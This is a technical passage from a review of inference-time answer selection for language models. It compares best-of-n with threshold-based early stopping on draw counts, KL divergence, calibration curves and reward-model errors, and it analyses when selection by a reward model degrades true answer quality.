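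| Base model | Maths accuracy, one answer | Maths accuracy, best of 32 | Maths accuracy, BEACON (draws) | AlpacaEval win rate, best of 32 | AlpacaEval win rate, BEACON (draws) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 20.0% | 33.4% | 32.8% (15.8) | 25.0% | 23.5% (14.5) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% (6.5) | 36.0% | 33.5% (7.8) |
| Grok-3-Mini | 89.0% | 95.5% | 94.8% (5.0) | 94.0% | 92.8% (4.0) |

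BEACON kept most of the benefit of best-of-32 with an eighth to a half of the draws. The differences in maths accuracy are about one problem in 120, too small to show whether BEACON is slightly worse or just as good. Win rates fell by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

However, best-of-32 can use many more draws than the best fixed n. If scores are normally distributed and the search cost per draw is a tenth of a standard deviation, the best fixed n is only 6. A smaller fixed n would therefore achieve some of the saving. To account for this, Wan and colleagues also compared the methods at the same average number of draws, and BEACON still had higher accuracy and higher scores.

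The paper recommends a default cost of 0.1 points of reward-model score per draw, which implies a judgement about how much a point is worth. If a draw costs one cent, as in the paper's illustration, the default values a point at ten cents. Few developers could say whether that is right, so the paper also suggests trying several costs on 50 to 100 prompts and looking for where further draws stop helping much. In the paper's calibration figures, raising the cost from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the average number of draws from 28.4 to 12.8 and lowered accuracy from 54.2 to 52.9 per cent. Raising it to 0.5 cut the average to 4.1 draws and lowered accuracy to 47.8 per cent.

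Wan and colleagues also used BEACON to generate training data for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Over seven rounds, accuracy was similar to that of training with best-of-16, with fewer draws. But the comparison was uneven, because the researchers adjusted BEACON's scores according to whether the final answer was correct and left the best-of-16 scores unadjusted. The adjustment may have made up for any loss from drawing fewer answers.

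The claim that BEACON stops at the best point depends on an accurate reward model, as the authors acknowledge. The maths experiments show that the scores were good enough on those problems at up to 32 draws, but they do not test what happens when the highest-scoring answers are bad.

### When waiting also costs

The analysis so far covers the number of draws but not the time they take. If the server can generate 40 draws in parallel, making them one at a time takes roughly 40 times as long as making them in a single batch. The delay may not matter in an overnight job, but a person waiting for a reply will notice it.

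Drawing answers in batches is faster but takes more draws and more memory. On maths problems, BEACON ran 2.85 times as fast when it generated eight answers at a time instead of one. The average number of draws rose from 15.8 to 19.4, because the system could not stop in the middle of a batch, and memory use rose by 65 per cent. Accuracy went up slightly, probably because of the extra draws.

Jacobson and colleagues go further and allow at most two batches. After drawing the first batch, the system uses the best score and the time taken to decide whether to draw a second and how large to make it. A slow first batch usually means that the server is busy and that a second would be slow too, so the system accepts a lower score when the first batch took longer. As Jacobson and colleagues point out, users may therefore get worse answers simply because they asked at a busy time.

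Their method works with score quantiles, which makes the calculations simple. If the best answer so far is at quantile u, the average improvement from N more draws is

N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N + 1)/(N + 1)

For u = 0.95 and N = 20, the expected gain from a second batch is 0.019, or about two percentile points. The system draws the second batch only if that gain outweighs the 20 extra draws and the longer wait.

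The formula also shows how many draws an ideal one-at-a-time rule could save. On the quantile scale, the rule's reservation value is 1 − √(2c), and it makes 1/√(2c) draws on average. To match the average quantile of best-of-40, it needs an average of 20.5 draws, a saving of 49 per cent. Restricting the search to two batches reduces the saving to 25 per cent, even if the system knows the distribution of scores. If the system has to estimate the distribution from the first batch, the saving falls to 10 per cent, even before accounting for waiting time.

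Jacobson and colleagues accounted for waiting time by converting seconds into an equivalent number of draws and adding that to the number of actual draws. The table shows how much their method reduced this total compared with best-of-40, at the same average quantile.

| How the wait depends on batch size | Cost of one second's wait | Saving, estimated distribution | Saving, known distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
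| Waiting is free | 0 draws | 10.1% | 25.0% |
| Same wait for any batch size | 10 draws | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| Same wait for any batch size | 100 draws | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Wait proportional to batch size | 10 draws | 14.0% | 28.2% |
| Wait proportional to batch size | 100 draws | 28.2% | 39.6% |

Adaptive stopping is almost useless when waiting is heavily penalised and the server can generate a batch of any size in the same time. Putting more answers in the first batch then adds no delay, so it is better than risking a second wait. Stopping early helps when the server generates answers one at a time, because a smaller batch saves time as well as computation. The 28.2 per cent saving in the last row depends heavily on reacting to slow servers. A version that ignored how long the first batch took saved only 9.9 per cent.

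These results come from simulation. The researchers reused stored pools of 960 scored answers per prompt and drew waiting times from a statistical model in which delays varied widely, so the savings on a real server could be quite different. They measured quality by an answer's rank under the reward model and did not check whether the higher-ranked answers were better.

### Meeting a standard over many choices

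The methods above search for a good answer to one prompt, whereas research on *satisficing bandits* concerns repeated choices among options whose average rewards are unknown, as when a retailer tries different stock levels. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2025), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, measure performance by *satisficing regret*. Each choice adds the amount by which the option's average reward falls short of a set standard, or nothing if it meets the standard. Their algorithm uses an ordinary learning method to find a promising option, tries it repeatedly, and abandons it if a cautious estimate of its average reward drops below the standard. If at least one option exceeds the standard, the expected total regret stays below a fixed bound however long the choices continue, though the bound grows as the best option's margin over the standard shrinks. If no option meets the standard,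 the algorithm does about as well as the ordinary learning method would at pursuing the best option, apart from logarithmic factors. They do not study language-model answers. Their result concerns the average reward of an option that can be used repeatedly, so it fits a choice between base models better than a choice between individual answers.

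## How the two rules change the distribution of answers

Both rules can return only answers that the base model could have written on its own, so they just change how often each answer appears. If no two answers have the same score, these changes depend on n or the pass rate alone, not on the reward model. Which rule selects more strongly depends on what we hold equal when comparing them.

### The density over score quantiles

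An answer drawn from the base model is equally likely to fall at any score quantile, so one answer in ten comes from the top tenth. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that working on this uniform scale loses little generality, because any set of scores can be mapped onto it. The base model's density is 1 everywhere on this scale, so the density after selection is also the density ratio.

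Under the max rule, the returned answer lies below quantile u only if all n draws do. Each draw does so with probability u, so together they do so with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density:

n·u^(n − 1)

With n = 16, an answer at the very top becomes 16 times as likely as under the base model. An answer at about the 83rd percentile keeps its original frequency, and one at the median becomes about 2,000 times rarer.

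Under the threshold rule with pass rate q, answers at quantile 1 − q or above pass. Draws are independent, so the first answer to pass is a random passing answer. Its density over quantiles is therefore 1/q in the top fraction q and zero below it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive the same result for what they call rewind-and-repeat in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*.

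Under the max rule, the density of returned answers keeps rising to the top of the scale, so the rule returns an answer at the 99th percentile more often than one at the 95th. The threshold rule returns them equally often if both meet the threshold.

### Mean quantile, KL divergence and density ratio

The mean quantile of the returned answers is also the rule's *win rate*, the chance that a returned answer outscores a fresh draw from the base model. For the max rule, the win rate is n/(n + 1), because the fresh draw is one of n + 1 answers that are equally likely to score highest. For the threshold rule, it is 1 − q/2, the midpoint of the passing range.

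The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the returned answers. Under the threshold rule, every returned answer has the ratio 1/q, so the divergence is ln(1/q). Under the max rule, the logarithm of the ratio at quantile u is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. The average of ln u over the returned answers is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

OpenAI gives both results in its post on Goodhart's law. A threshold rule with a pass rate of 1/n has a KL divergence of exactly ln n. The max rule's KL divergence is almost one nat lower when n is large, even though best-of-n also does something like taking the top 1/n of the distribution.

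| Measure | Max rule | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| Density at quantile u | n·u^(n − 1) | 1/q from 1 − q upwards, 0 below |
| Mean quantile | n/(n + 1) | 1 − q/2 |
| KL divergence | ln n − (n − 1)/n | ln(1/q) |
| Largest density ratio | n | 1/q |
| Average draws | n | 1/q |
| Share of outputs from the top fraction δ | 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ | δ/q, or all of them if δ exceeds q |

Neither rule can move far from the base model without many draws, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws. In tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach a divergence of about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before true quality began to fall. The max rule needs about 60,000 draws to reach that divergence, and the threshold rule needs about 22,000.

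A developer rarely knows the pass rate q for a given prompt, but can estimate the threshold rule's KL divergence, ln(1/q), from the number of draws the rule makes. Beirami and colleagues show that if the rule stops at draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) averages ln(1/q) over repeated runs. A run that stops at the first draw contributes 0, and one that stops at the fourth contributes 1.83. The sum varies a lot between runs, so the estimate needs many of them.

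### The rules compared at sixteen draws

The next table compares the max rule at n = 16 with three threshold rules. Each threshold rule matches it on one measure: average draws, mean quantile or KL divergence.

| Rule | Average draws | Mean quantile | KL divergence (nats) | Largest density ratio | Outputs from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max rule, n = 16 | 16 | 0.941 | 1.84 | 16 | 14.9% |
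| Threshold, equal draws | 16 | 0.969 | 2.77 | 16 | 16.0% |
| Threshold, equal mean quantile | 8.5 | 0.941 | 2.14 | 8.5 | 8.5% |
| Threshold, equal KL divergence | 6.3 | 0.920 | 1.84 | 6.3 | 6.3% |

For the same average number of draws, the threshold rule selects more strongly than the max rule. It returns only answers from the top sixteenth, whereas a batch of 16 contains no such answer 36 per cent of the time, and the max rule then returns a lower-scoring one.

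The threshold rule also returns answers from the top 1 per cent of scores slightly more often than the max rule, 16 per cent of the time against 14.9. At an average of 100 draws, the gap widens to 100 per cent against 63. A developer who distrusts the very highest scores therefore gains no protection by switching to a threshold rule with the same average number of draws.

A looser threshold gives protection by returning fewer answers from the extreme top. With n = 16, a threshold at about the 88th percentile gives the same mean quantile as the max rule. The threshold rule then needs (n + 1)/2 draws on average, or 8.5, and its share of outputs from the top 1 per cent falls to 8.5 per cent. The max rule's outputs are more widely spread. More of them come from the extreme top, but 13 per cent fall below the 88th percentile, where this threshold rule returns nothing.

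Matching the two rules' KL divergence requires an even looser threshold, which takes about n/e draws on average when n is large. The threshold rule then has a lower mean quantile than the max rule, 0.920 against 0.941, but makes only 6.3 draws on average. This agrees with Beirami and colleagues' conclusion that best-of-n gives the better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, while the threshold rule raises the score more for a given amount of computation.

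The table assumes the same pass rate on every prompt, but a threshold set at one raw score has a different pass rate on each. The max rule's figures don't need this assumption because, as *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) notes, the rule's win rate and KL divergence are the same on every prompt. Suppose half of the base model's answers pass on easy prompts and one in fifty on hard ones, and the two kinds of prompt are equally common. The threshold rule then averages 26 draws and a mean quantile of 0.87, whereas the max rule with n = 26 reaches 0.96. The threshold rule loses its advantage at equal draws because it uses nearly all of its draws on the hard prompts. That may still be sensible if a given score means the same quality on both kinds of prompt, but the mean quantile can't show whether it is, because it only compares answers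 to the same prompt.

### When KL divergence and the density ratio disagree

In the row with equal mean quantiles, the threshold rule has a higher KL divergence than the max rule (2.14 nats against 1.84), but its largest density ratio is only about half as large. The threshold rule is therefore further from the base model by KL divergence but closer by largest density ratio. This ordering holds for any threshold that takes between 6.3 and 16 draws on average.

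It arises because KL divergence is an average. The max rule returns some middling answers, whose small density ratios lower that average. The largest density ratio depends only on the answer that selection favours most.

A family of measures called *Rényi divergences* connects the two. At order 1 the Rényi divergence is the KL divergence. At order 2 it is the logarithm of the average density ratio among returned answers, and as the order grows it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio. For the threshold rule it is ln(1/q) at every order, since all returned answers share one ratio. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula for best-of-n, as an upper bound that is exact when scores are continuous:

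ln[nᵅ/(α(n − 1) + 1)]/(α − 1)

With n = 16, the max rule has a Rényi divergence of 1.84 at order 1, 2.11 at order 2 and 2.24 at order 3, rising to 2.77 as the order goes to infinity. The threshold rule with the same mean quantile has a divergence of 2.14 at every order, so the max rule has the lower divergence up to order 2 and the higher one from order 3.

The choice between KL divergence and the largest density ratio depends on the concern. Beirami and colleagues treat a small KL divergence as a sign that selection has largely preserved the base model's other abilities. The largest density ratio limits how much selection can amplify a rare bad answer, so it appears in worst-case guarantees for untrustworthy scores. If the base model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 draws, best-of-16 returns it at most once in 625 prompts, and the threshold rule with the same mean quantile returns it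 at most once in about 1,180.

Among distributions with a given mean quantile, the one with the lowest KL divergence has a density on this scale proportional to e^(λu) for some constant λ. Khalaf and colleagues call it the *exponential tilt*. For a mean quantile of 0.941, λ is 17 and the KL divergence is 1.833 nats. The max rule has a KL divergence of 1.835 nats, almost the minimum. The threshold rule's is about 0.31 nats above the minimum because its density jumps at the threshold instead of rising smoothly.

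The threshold rule has the lowest KL divergence under a different requirement, that every returned answer must pass. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) shows that, among all distributions containing only passing answers, the one closest to the base model comes from returning the first answer that passes. Anything more selective adds to the divergence. For example, waiting for two passing answers and returning the higher-scoring one doubles the average number of draws and adds 0.19 nats.

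This near-optimality concerns the proxy score. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) point out in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that best-of-n's performance in practice still depends critically on the quality of the proxy. Two rules with the same KL divergence can also differ in their exposure to the proxy's errors. In the table, the max rule draws 14.9 per cent of its outputs from the top 1 per cent of scores, and the threshold rule with equal KL divergence draws 6.3 per cent. If the reward model is wrong only in that top 1 per cent, the max rule's outputs come from the faulty region more than twice as often. OpenAI similarly found that "not all nats are equal" when it compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning. The curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted to best-of-n to predict true quality from KL divergence may therefore not hold for a threshold rule.

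### A limit set by the number of draws

Under both rules, the largest density ratio equals the average number of draws. No rule that returns one of its own draws can have a ratio larger than its average number of draws. If the base model produces an answer in a given set with probability p, a rule that makes K draws on average gets pK answers in that set on average. This holds even when earlier draws determine whether to continue, because the choice to continue doesn't depend on the result of the next draw. The rule can return an answer from the set only if it has drawn one, which happens with probability at most pK. Selection therefore multiplies the frequency of any answer by at most K.

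Goc and Flamich (2024), in *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers*, prove this limit for rules that stop at the draw they return. They study data compression, where a sender and receiver share a sequence of random draws and the sender transmits the position of the chosen one. For selection from a pool of fixed size, *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023) likewise starts its lower bounds from the upper limit on the density ratio.

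With an average of 16 draws, no rule can raise the density above 16 anywhere. The max rule reaches this limit only at the very top of the scale, whereas the threshold rule reaches it for every passing answer, across the whole top sixteenth. The threshold rule therefore has the highest mean quantile of any rule with the same average number of draws. This fits the earlier result that a fixed threshold is the best stopping rule when the distribution is known.

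The limit also means that a system cannot reproduce the max rule's exact output distribution with fewer draws by stopping early. Matching best-of-16 would still take at least 16 draws on average, so using fewer means accepting a different distribution.

### Repeated answers and tied scores

The formulas for the max rule assume that draws almost never repeat. Beirami and colleagues show that ln n − (n − 1)/n, which researchers long treated as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n, is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, a model gives a good or a bad answer with equal probability. Best-of-n returns the bad answer only if all n draws are bad, so as n grows it returns the good one almost every time. This at most doubles the good answer's probability, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and grows without limit.

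Repetition also makes the formula overestimate the KL divergence in the earlier example with three possible answers. At n = 64, the formula gives 3.17 nats, but the true value is 2.45.

For long answers the error is usually negligible. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 16 and no answer more likely than one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. *BoNBoN* also describes the formula as very close for language models, because each possible response has such a low probability. The error is larger for prompts with short, predictable answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", where Beirami and colleagues found the formula noticeably too high by around n = 20.

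The threshold rule's KL divergence is exactly ln(1/q) even when answers repeat, provided that q is the true pass rate. In the two-answer example, a threshold that accepts only the good answer always returns that answer and requires two draws on average. Under the max rule, the probability of returning the good answer only approaches 1 as n grows. But repeated answers limit the pass rates a developer can choose. The only possible rates in this example are 0.5 and 1, so no threshold has a pass rate of 0.1.

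### The capped threshold rule as a max rule with clipped scores

If the threshold rule stops after at most n draws and returns the best answer when none passes, it has the same output distribution as the max rule applied to n answers with *clipped* scores, with ties broken at random. Clipping replaces every score above the threshold with the threshold itself, so all passing answers tie.

There are two cases.

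- If no answer passes, clipping has changed nothing. Both procedures return the highest-scoring of the n answers.
- If at least one answer passes, the clipped max rule returns a random passing answer and the capped threshold rule returns the first. The draws are independent, so their order says nothing about their scores, and the first passing answer is as good as a random one.

At least one of n draws passes with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The rule then spreads its outputs evenly over the top fraction q. Its density is therefore

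- n·u^(n − 1) below quantile 1 − q, exactly as for the max rule, and
- (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)/q from quantile 1 − q upwards.

The average number of draws is also (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)/q. The system always makes the first draw, then makes the second with probability 1 − q, the third with probability (1 − q)², and so on up to the nth, and the average is the sum of these probabilities. So the capped rule, like the uncapped rule, reaches the limit on the density ratio for every passing answer. The capped rule becomes the plain threshold rule if the cap is very large, and the max rule if the pass rate is very small.

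| Rule, at most 16 draws | Average draws | Mean quantile | KL divergence (nats) | Outputs from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate 25% | 4.0 | 0.873 | 1.34 | 4.0% |
| Pass rate 6.25% | 10.3 | 0.938 | 1.81 | 10.3% |
| Pass rate 1% | 14.9 | 0.941 | 1.83 | 14.9% |
| Max rule, n = 16 | 16 | 0.941 | 1.84 | 14.9% |

With a pass rate of 6.25 per cent, the capped rule avoids more than a third of the draws and lowers the mean quantile by only 0.003. With the same cap, stopping early also returns fewer answers from the top 1 per cent of scores, but only because the system makes fewer draws.

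The result depends heavily on what the rule returns when no draw passes. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* analyses a rejection sampler that returns its first draw if it has accepted none. With a pass rate of 6.25 per cent and a cap of 16, a threshold rule that did this would return a random failing answer on 36 per cent of prompts, and its mean quantile would drop from 0.938 to 0.79. If the system abstains on those prompts instead, the answers it returns have a mean quantile of 0.969.

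When the score is pass or fail, as when a program is run against a set of tests, clipping at a pass has no effect, so the max rule with random tie-breaking has the same output distribution as the capped threshold rule. The only advantage of a system that generates 16 programs and returns one that passes, over one that stops at the first pass, is that it can generate all 16 at once.

With graded scores and the same cap, stopping early changes only which passing answer the search returns. Both rules return a passing answer equally often, and if none passes they return the same failing one. Any difference in true quality between them therefore depends on the top fraction q of the calibration curve, which gives the average true quality at each score quantile.

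## When stopping early gives better answers

Suppose a system can draw up to 16 answers, and the third passes the threshold. It can return that answer, or make the other thirteen draws and return the answer with the highest score. The extra draws can't lower the proxy score of the returned answer, but they improve its true quality only if quality keeps rising with the score above the threshold.

### The calibration curve

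The *calibration curve*, Q(u), is the average true quality of the base model's answers at score quantile u. If quality is measured by correctness, Q(0.95) = 0.7 means that 70 per cent of answers at the 95th percentile of scores are correct. To estimate the curve, a developer ranks a batch of answers to each prompt by score, checks every answer, and averages the results at each rank across prompts.

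*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) contains a rough curve of this kind. The researchers generated 20 answers to each prompt from a safety dataset, scored them for harmlessness with a reward model, and asked GPT-4 which ones were harmless. The share of harmless answers rose with the score and exceeded 90 per cent above a score of −12, on a scale from −36 to 0. Above −12, a higher score therefore adds little to the chance that an answer is harmless. But the experiment divided raw scores into only six bins, too few to reveal a fault in the top 1 per cent.

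The true quality that each rule achieves follows from the densities in the previous section. For the max rule, it is

∫₀¹ Q(u)·n·u^(n − 1) du

For the threshold rule with pass rate q, it is the plain average of Q over the top fraction q:

(1/q) ∫ Q(u) du, from u = 1 − q to u = 1

Gui and colleagues point out that the first formula depends only on the ranks of the scores, so doubling every score or squeezing them all into a narrow range makes no difference. In reinforcement learning, the gaps between scores matter too. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training can be extremely slow with a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly, if the scores barely differ. For selection among draws, a perfect ranking is enough to ensure that Q never falls and that more draws never make the max rule's answers worse on average.

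Gui and colleagues also calculate the expected effect of one more draw on quality. The draw changes the result only if it outscores the best answer so far, and the gain or loss is then the difference in Q between the two quantiles. After n draws, the chance that the best answer is below quantile u and the next draw is above it is uⁿ(1 − u), which is largest at u = n/(n + 1). The effect of the 17th draw therefore depends mainly on the curve near the 94th percentile, and that of the 100th draw on the curve near the 99th. If the curve rises to a single peak and then falls, quality under the max rule also has a single peak as n grows, so once an extra draw stops helping on average, later draws won't help either.

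### The effect of stopping at the same cap

The slope of Q above the threshold determines whether early stopping improves quality. Suppose the max rule and the capped threshold rule run on the same n draws, and the threshold rule returns the best answer if none passes. The two rules return different answers only if a later draw outscores the first one to pass. Both answers are then above the threshold, and the max rule's is at the higher quantile.

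Both rules select answers using only their scores, so the expected quality of a returned answer is Q at its quantile. If Q rises throughout the range above the threshold, the max rule's answer is better on average whenever the two rules return different answers, so stopping early loses quality. If Q falls throughout that range, the early-stopping answer is better on average whenever they differ. If Q is flat, the rules return equally good answers on average, and stopping early saves draws without losing quality.

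If answer quality keeps rising with reward score past the threshold and then falls, either rule can give better answers on average. With n = 10 and a pass rate of 10 per cent, the capped threshold rule has a probability density of 6.5 across the whole passing range. The max rule's density rises from 3.9 at the threshold to 10 at the top, and equals 6.5 at about the 95.3rd percentile. Early stopping therefore returns more answers from between the 90th and 95.3rd percentiles and fewer from above. It gives better answers on average if mean quality is higher in the lower band than in the upper one, with each percentile weighted by the gap between the two densities.

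The result changes if the rules have the same average number of draws instead of the same cap. The threshold rule then selects more strongly, as shown earlier, and if Q never falls it is at least as good as the max rule. On a rising curve, a developer who adds a threshold to an existing best-of-16 system gives up some quality to save draws, but can get better results overall by using the saved draws to search longer on other prompts.

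### A rising curve and a collapsing one

The table applies these rules to two invented cases. In the first, scores are normally distributed and true quality is proportional to the score, so the mean score, in standard deviations above average, also measures quality. In the second, quality equals the score quantile up to the 99th percentile and is zero above it, so the reward model ranks 99 per cent of answers perfectly and is completely wrong about the rest. Randomly chosen answers have an average quality of 0 in the first case and 0.490 in the second.

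| Rule | Average draws | Quality, rising curve | Quality, collapsing curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max rule, n = 10 | 10 | 1.539 | 0.814 |
| Max rule, n = 16 | 16 | 1.766 | 0.793 |
| Max rule, n = 100 | 100 | 2.508 | 0.359 |
| Threshold at the top 10% | 10 | 1.755 | 0.851 |
| Threshold at the top 10%, at most 10 draws, then the best so far | 6.5 | 1.470 | 0.839 |
| Threshold at the top 1% | 100 | 2.665 | 0 |

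On the rising curve, stopping at the first draw in the top 10 per cent takes ten draws on average and does nearly as well as the max rule does with sixteen. With a cap of ten draws, stopping early lowers the mean from 1.539 to 1.470, as the slope result predicts, but uses about a third fewer draws.

On the collapsing curve, the max rule does best at n = 9 or n = 10, with a quality of 0.814. The threshold rule set at the top 10 per cent does better with the same average number of draws. It also does better with a cap of ten draws, even though Q rises over most of the passing range, because the collapse at the very top lowers quality more than the rise increases it. One passing answer in ten is worthless. The max rule returns a worthless answer about as often, but it also returns many answers from below the 90th percentile, which the uncapped threshold rule never does.

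The threshold rule does far worse than the max rule when the threshold is strict. If only the top 1 per cent of answers pass, every answer that passes is worthless. Best-of-100, which uses the same average number of draws, still achieves 0.359 because 37 per cent of its batches contain no answer from the faulty region.

The best threshold for this curve accepts the top 14 per cent and achieves 0.859. Answers at that threshold are as good as the average passing answer. Lowering it would admit answers worse than that average, and raising it would exclude answers better than the average. This holds for any smooth curve whose best threshold is somewhere in the middle, and that threshold lies below the peak of the curve.

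### Errors that bend the curve

Gui and colleagues examine a score equal to true quality plus an independent error, where quality has a fixed range. Whether Q falls then depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose half of the base model's answers to a prompt are correct, and a correct answer is worth one point and a wrong one nothing. A reward-model score of 5 then comes either from a correct answer with an error of 4 or from a wrong answer with an error of 5. The answer is probably correct if an error of 5 is much rarer than an error of 4, but if the two are almost equally common, the chance that it is correct stays near one half.

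If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 5 is 90 times rarer than an error of 4, and an error of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than an error of 9. Higher scores are therefore increasingly strong evidence of quality. Under the Laplace distribution, each extra point of error is rarer by the same factor, 2.7 at a scale of 1, so the evidence stops getting stronger as scores rise. Under a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the factor shrinks towards 1 as errors grow. An extreme score is then almost no evidence of quality, and the top-scoring answers are no better than average.

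The next table gives the chance that an answer with each of four scores is correct, calculated from Gui and colleagues' formulas. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. In the last row, the errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 2 for wrong ones.

| Error | Score 1 | Score 3 | Score 5 | Score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
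| Normal | 62% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Heavy-tailed | 64% | 75% | 68% | 60% |
| Normal, larger for wrong answers | 69% | 45% | 2% | under 0.1% |

With independent errors, Q can fall only if the logarithm of the error density is not concave. The logarithm is concave for normal and Laplace errors, so average quality never falls as the max rule draws more samples or as a threshold gets stricter. It is not concave for heavy-tailed errors. In the third row of the table, the max rule does best at n = 11, even if every error is three times as large. The weight of the tail determines where quality peaks, and the size of the errors mainly affects how high the peak is.

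A reward model that is more accurate on ordinary answers delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. In Gui and colleagues' simulations with very heavy-tailed errors, raising the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the best n only from 12 to 32. The drop in quality from the peak to n = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30, on a scale with a range of about 3.5.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved similar results for the threshold rule. They study the average quality of answers scoring at least t, and suggest this as a model of a satisficer that picks acceptable actions at random. If the errors are independent of quality and their tail is heavy enough compared with that of quality, the average quality of passing answers returns to the base model's average as t rises. This happens because an extremely high score is then usually due to a large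 error alone, so taking the first acceptable answer gives no protection if the threshold is extreme. If the tail of the errors instead shrinks faster than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit as t rises.

Kwa and colleagues mainly study reinforcement learning, where developers often penalise KL divergence to keep the model close to its starting point. They show that this penalty can fail when scores are heavy-tailed, because a model can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence by very rarely producing an answer with an extremely high score. Best-of-n can't do this, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely.

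Gui and colleagues prove that if any fixed share of the errors is heavy-tailed, however small, Q eventually falls back to the average at the highest scores. A smaller share only delays the decline. Tests with small n can't rule this out, because a fault confined to the top 0.1 per cent of scores changes the correctness of best-of-32 by at most 3 percentage points, but that of best-of-1,000 by up to 63. Under the threshold rule, the same fault can affect 0.8 per cent of outputs if the top eighth of scores passes, and 10 per cent if only the top 1 per cent does.

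### Errors that depend on the answer

A reward model's errors are unlikely to be independent of quality, and the last row of the earlier table shows how much this matters. Correct answers in that row score higher on average, and no error is heavy-tailed. But almost every answer that scores 5 is wrong, because that score is four standard deviations above the average for correct answers and only two and a half above the average for wrong ones. Gui and colleagues simulated errors that grew larger as quality fell. In four of their six settings, quality under the max rule peaked between n = 4 and n = 32 and then declined, in the worst case falling below that of a random answer. One of the reward models that failed this way ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly.

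Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the score is right on average at every level of quality. Quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Answers within one standard deviation of average receive scores with normal errors of standard deviation 2. All other answers receive a score exactly equal to their quality. A score of 6 is then over 300,000 times as likely to come from a mediocre answer with a lucky error as from an answer of quality 6. As the threshold rises, the average quality of passing answers approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the mediocre answers the better ones need less luck to pass, so they dominate at high thresholds.)

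They think this kind of dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall. They found little sign of heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. One of these, Starling-7B, produced close to normally distributed scores on 16,000 texts generated by Llama 2. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, which would not cause a decline if they were independent of quality. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors that the open ones lack, or that a better search would have found extreme scores in the open ones.

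Dependent errors can also make early stopping harmful. If the labels in the last row of the table are swapped, wrong answers score one point higher on average, but correct answers have the wider spread. The chance that an answer is correct is then 31 per cent at a score of 1, 55 per cent at 3 and 98 per cent at 5. A system that stops at the first answer above 1 misses the range in which the score is informative. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes this pattern, in which accuracy first falls and then recovers as n grows. The paper's method uses the spread of the scores to decide whether to stop early, so it can't distinguish this pattern from the opposite one, in which the scores look the same. The harmful pattern was rare in labelled answers from real reward models. When the method stopped early only if the average scores of the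 two groups differed by at least one point, it still caught 57 per cent of the possible cases of reward hacking, and the harmful pattern made up 0.4 per cent of cases.

### What happens with real reward models

Gui and colleagues estimated calibration curves from a public collection of answers with known correctness. The collection covers five fields (competition maths, graduate-level science, general knowledge, programming, and following precise instructions), with about 500 prompts per field and 32 answers per prompt. Four base models generated the answers and thirteen reward models scored them, giving 65 pairs of field and reward model.

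For each pair, the researchers calculated a *tail excess*, the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring of the 32 minus the share among all 32. Although they do not present it this way, the tail excess also equals the threshold rule's gain over returning a random answer when the threshold passes the top eighth, because the rule then returns a random member of those four.

The tail excess was negative in six of the 65 pairs, all six in programming. In those pairs, a threshold at the top eighth does worse than choosing an answer at random. In the other 59, it does at least as well.

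For four of the six, quality fell from the first extra draw, so Gui and colleagues' figures also show how best-of-32 compares with a random answer. The comparison of the two rules below is not in their paper but follows from those figures.

| Reward model (programming) | Threshold at the top eighth | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | −15.7 points | −16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | −11.4 points | −17.1 points |
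| Nemotron-340B | −6.8 points | −7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | −3.9 points | −4.5 points |

The threshold rule does less harm in all four cases and uses a quarter of the draws, but three of the differences are under a point. Returning the first answer without scoring it would beat both rules. The remaining two reward models, Eurus-7B and a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, did best at n = 2 and then lost 5.9 and 4.3 points by n = 32. After correction for the number of pairs tested, the declines for the Skywork model and InternLM2-1.8B might be due to chance.

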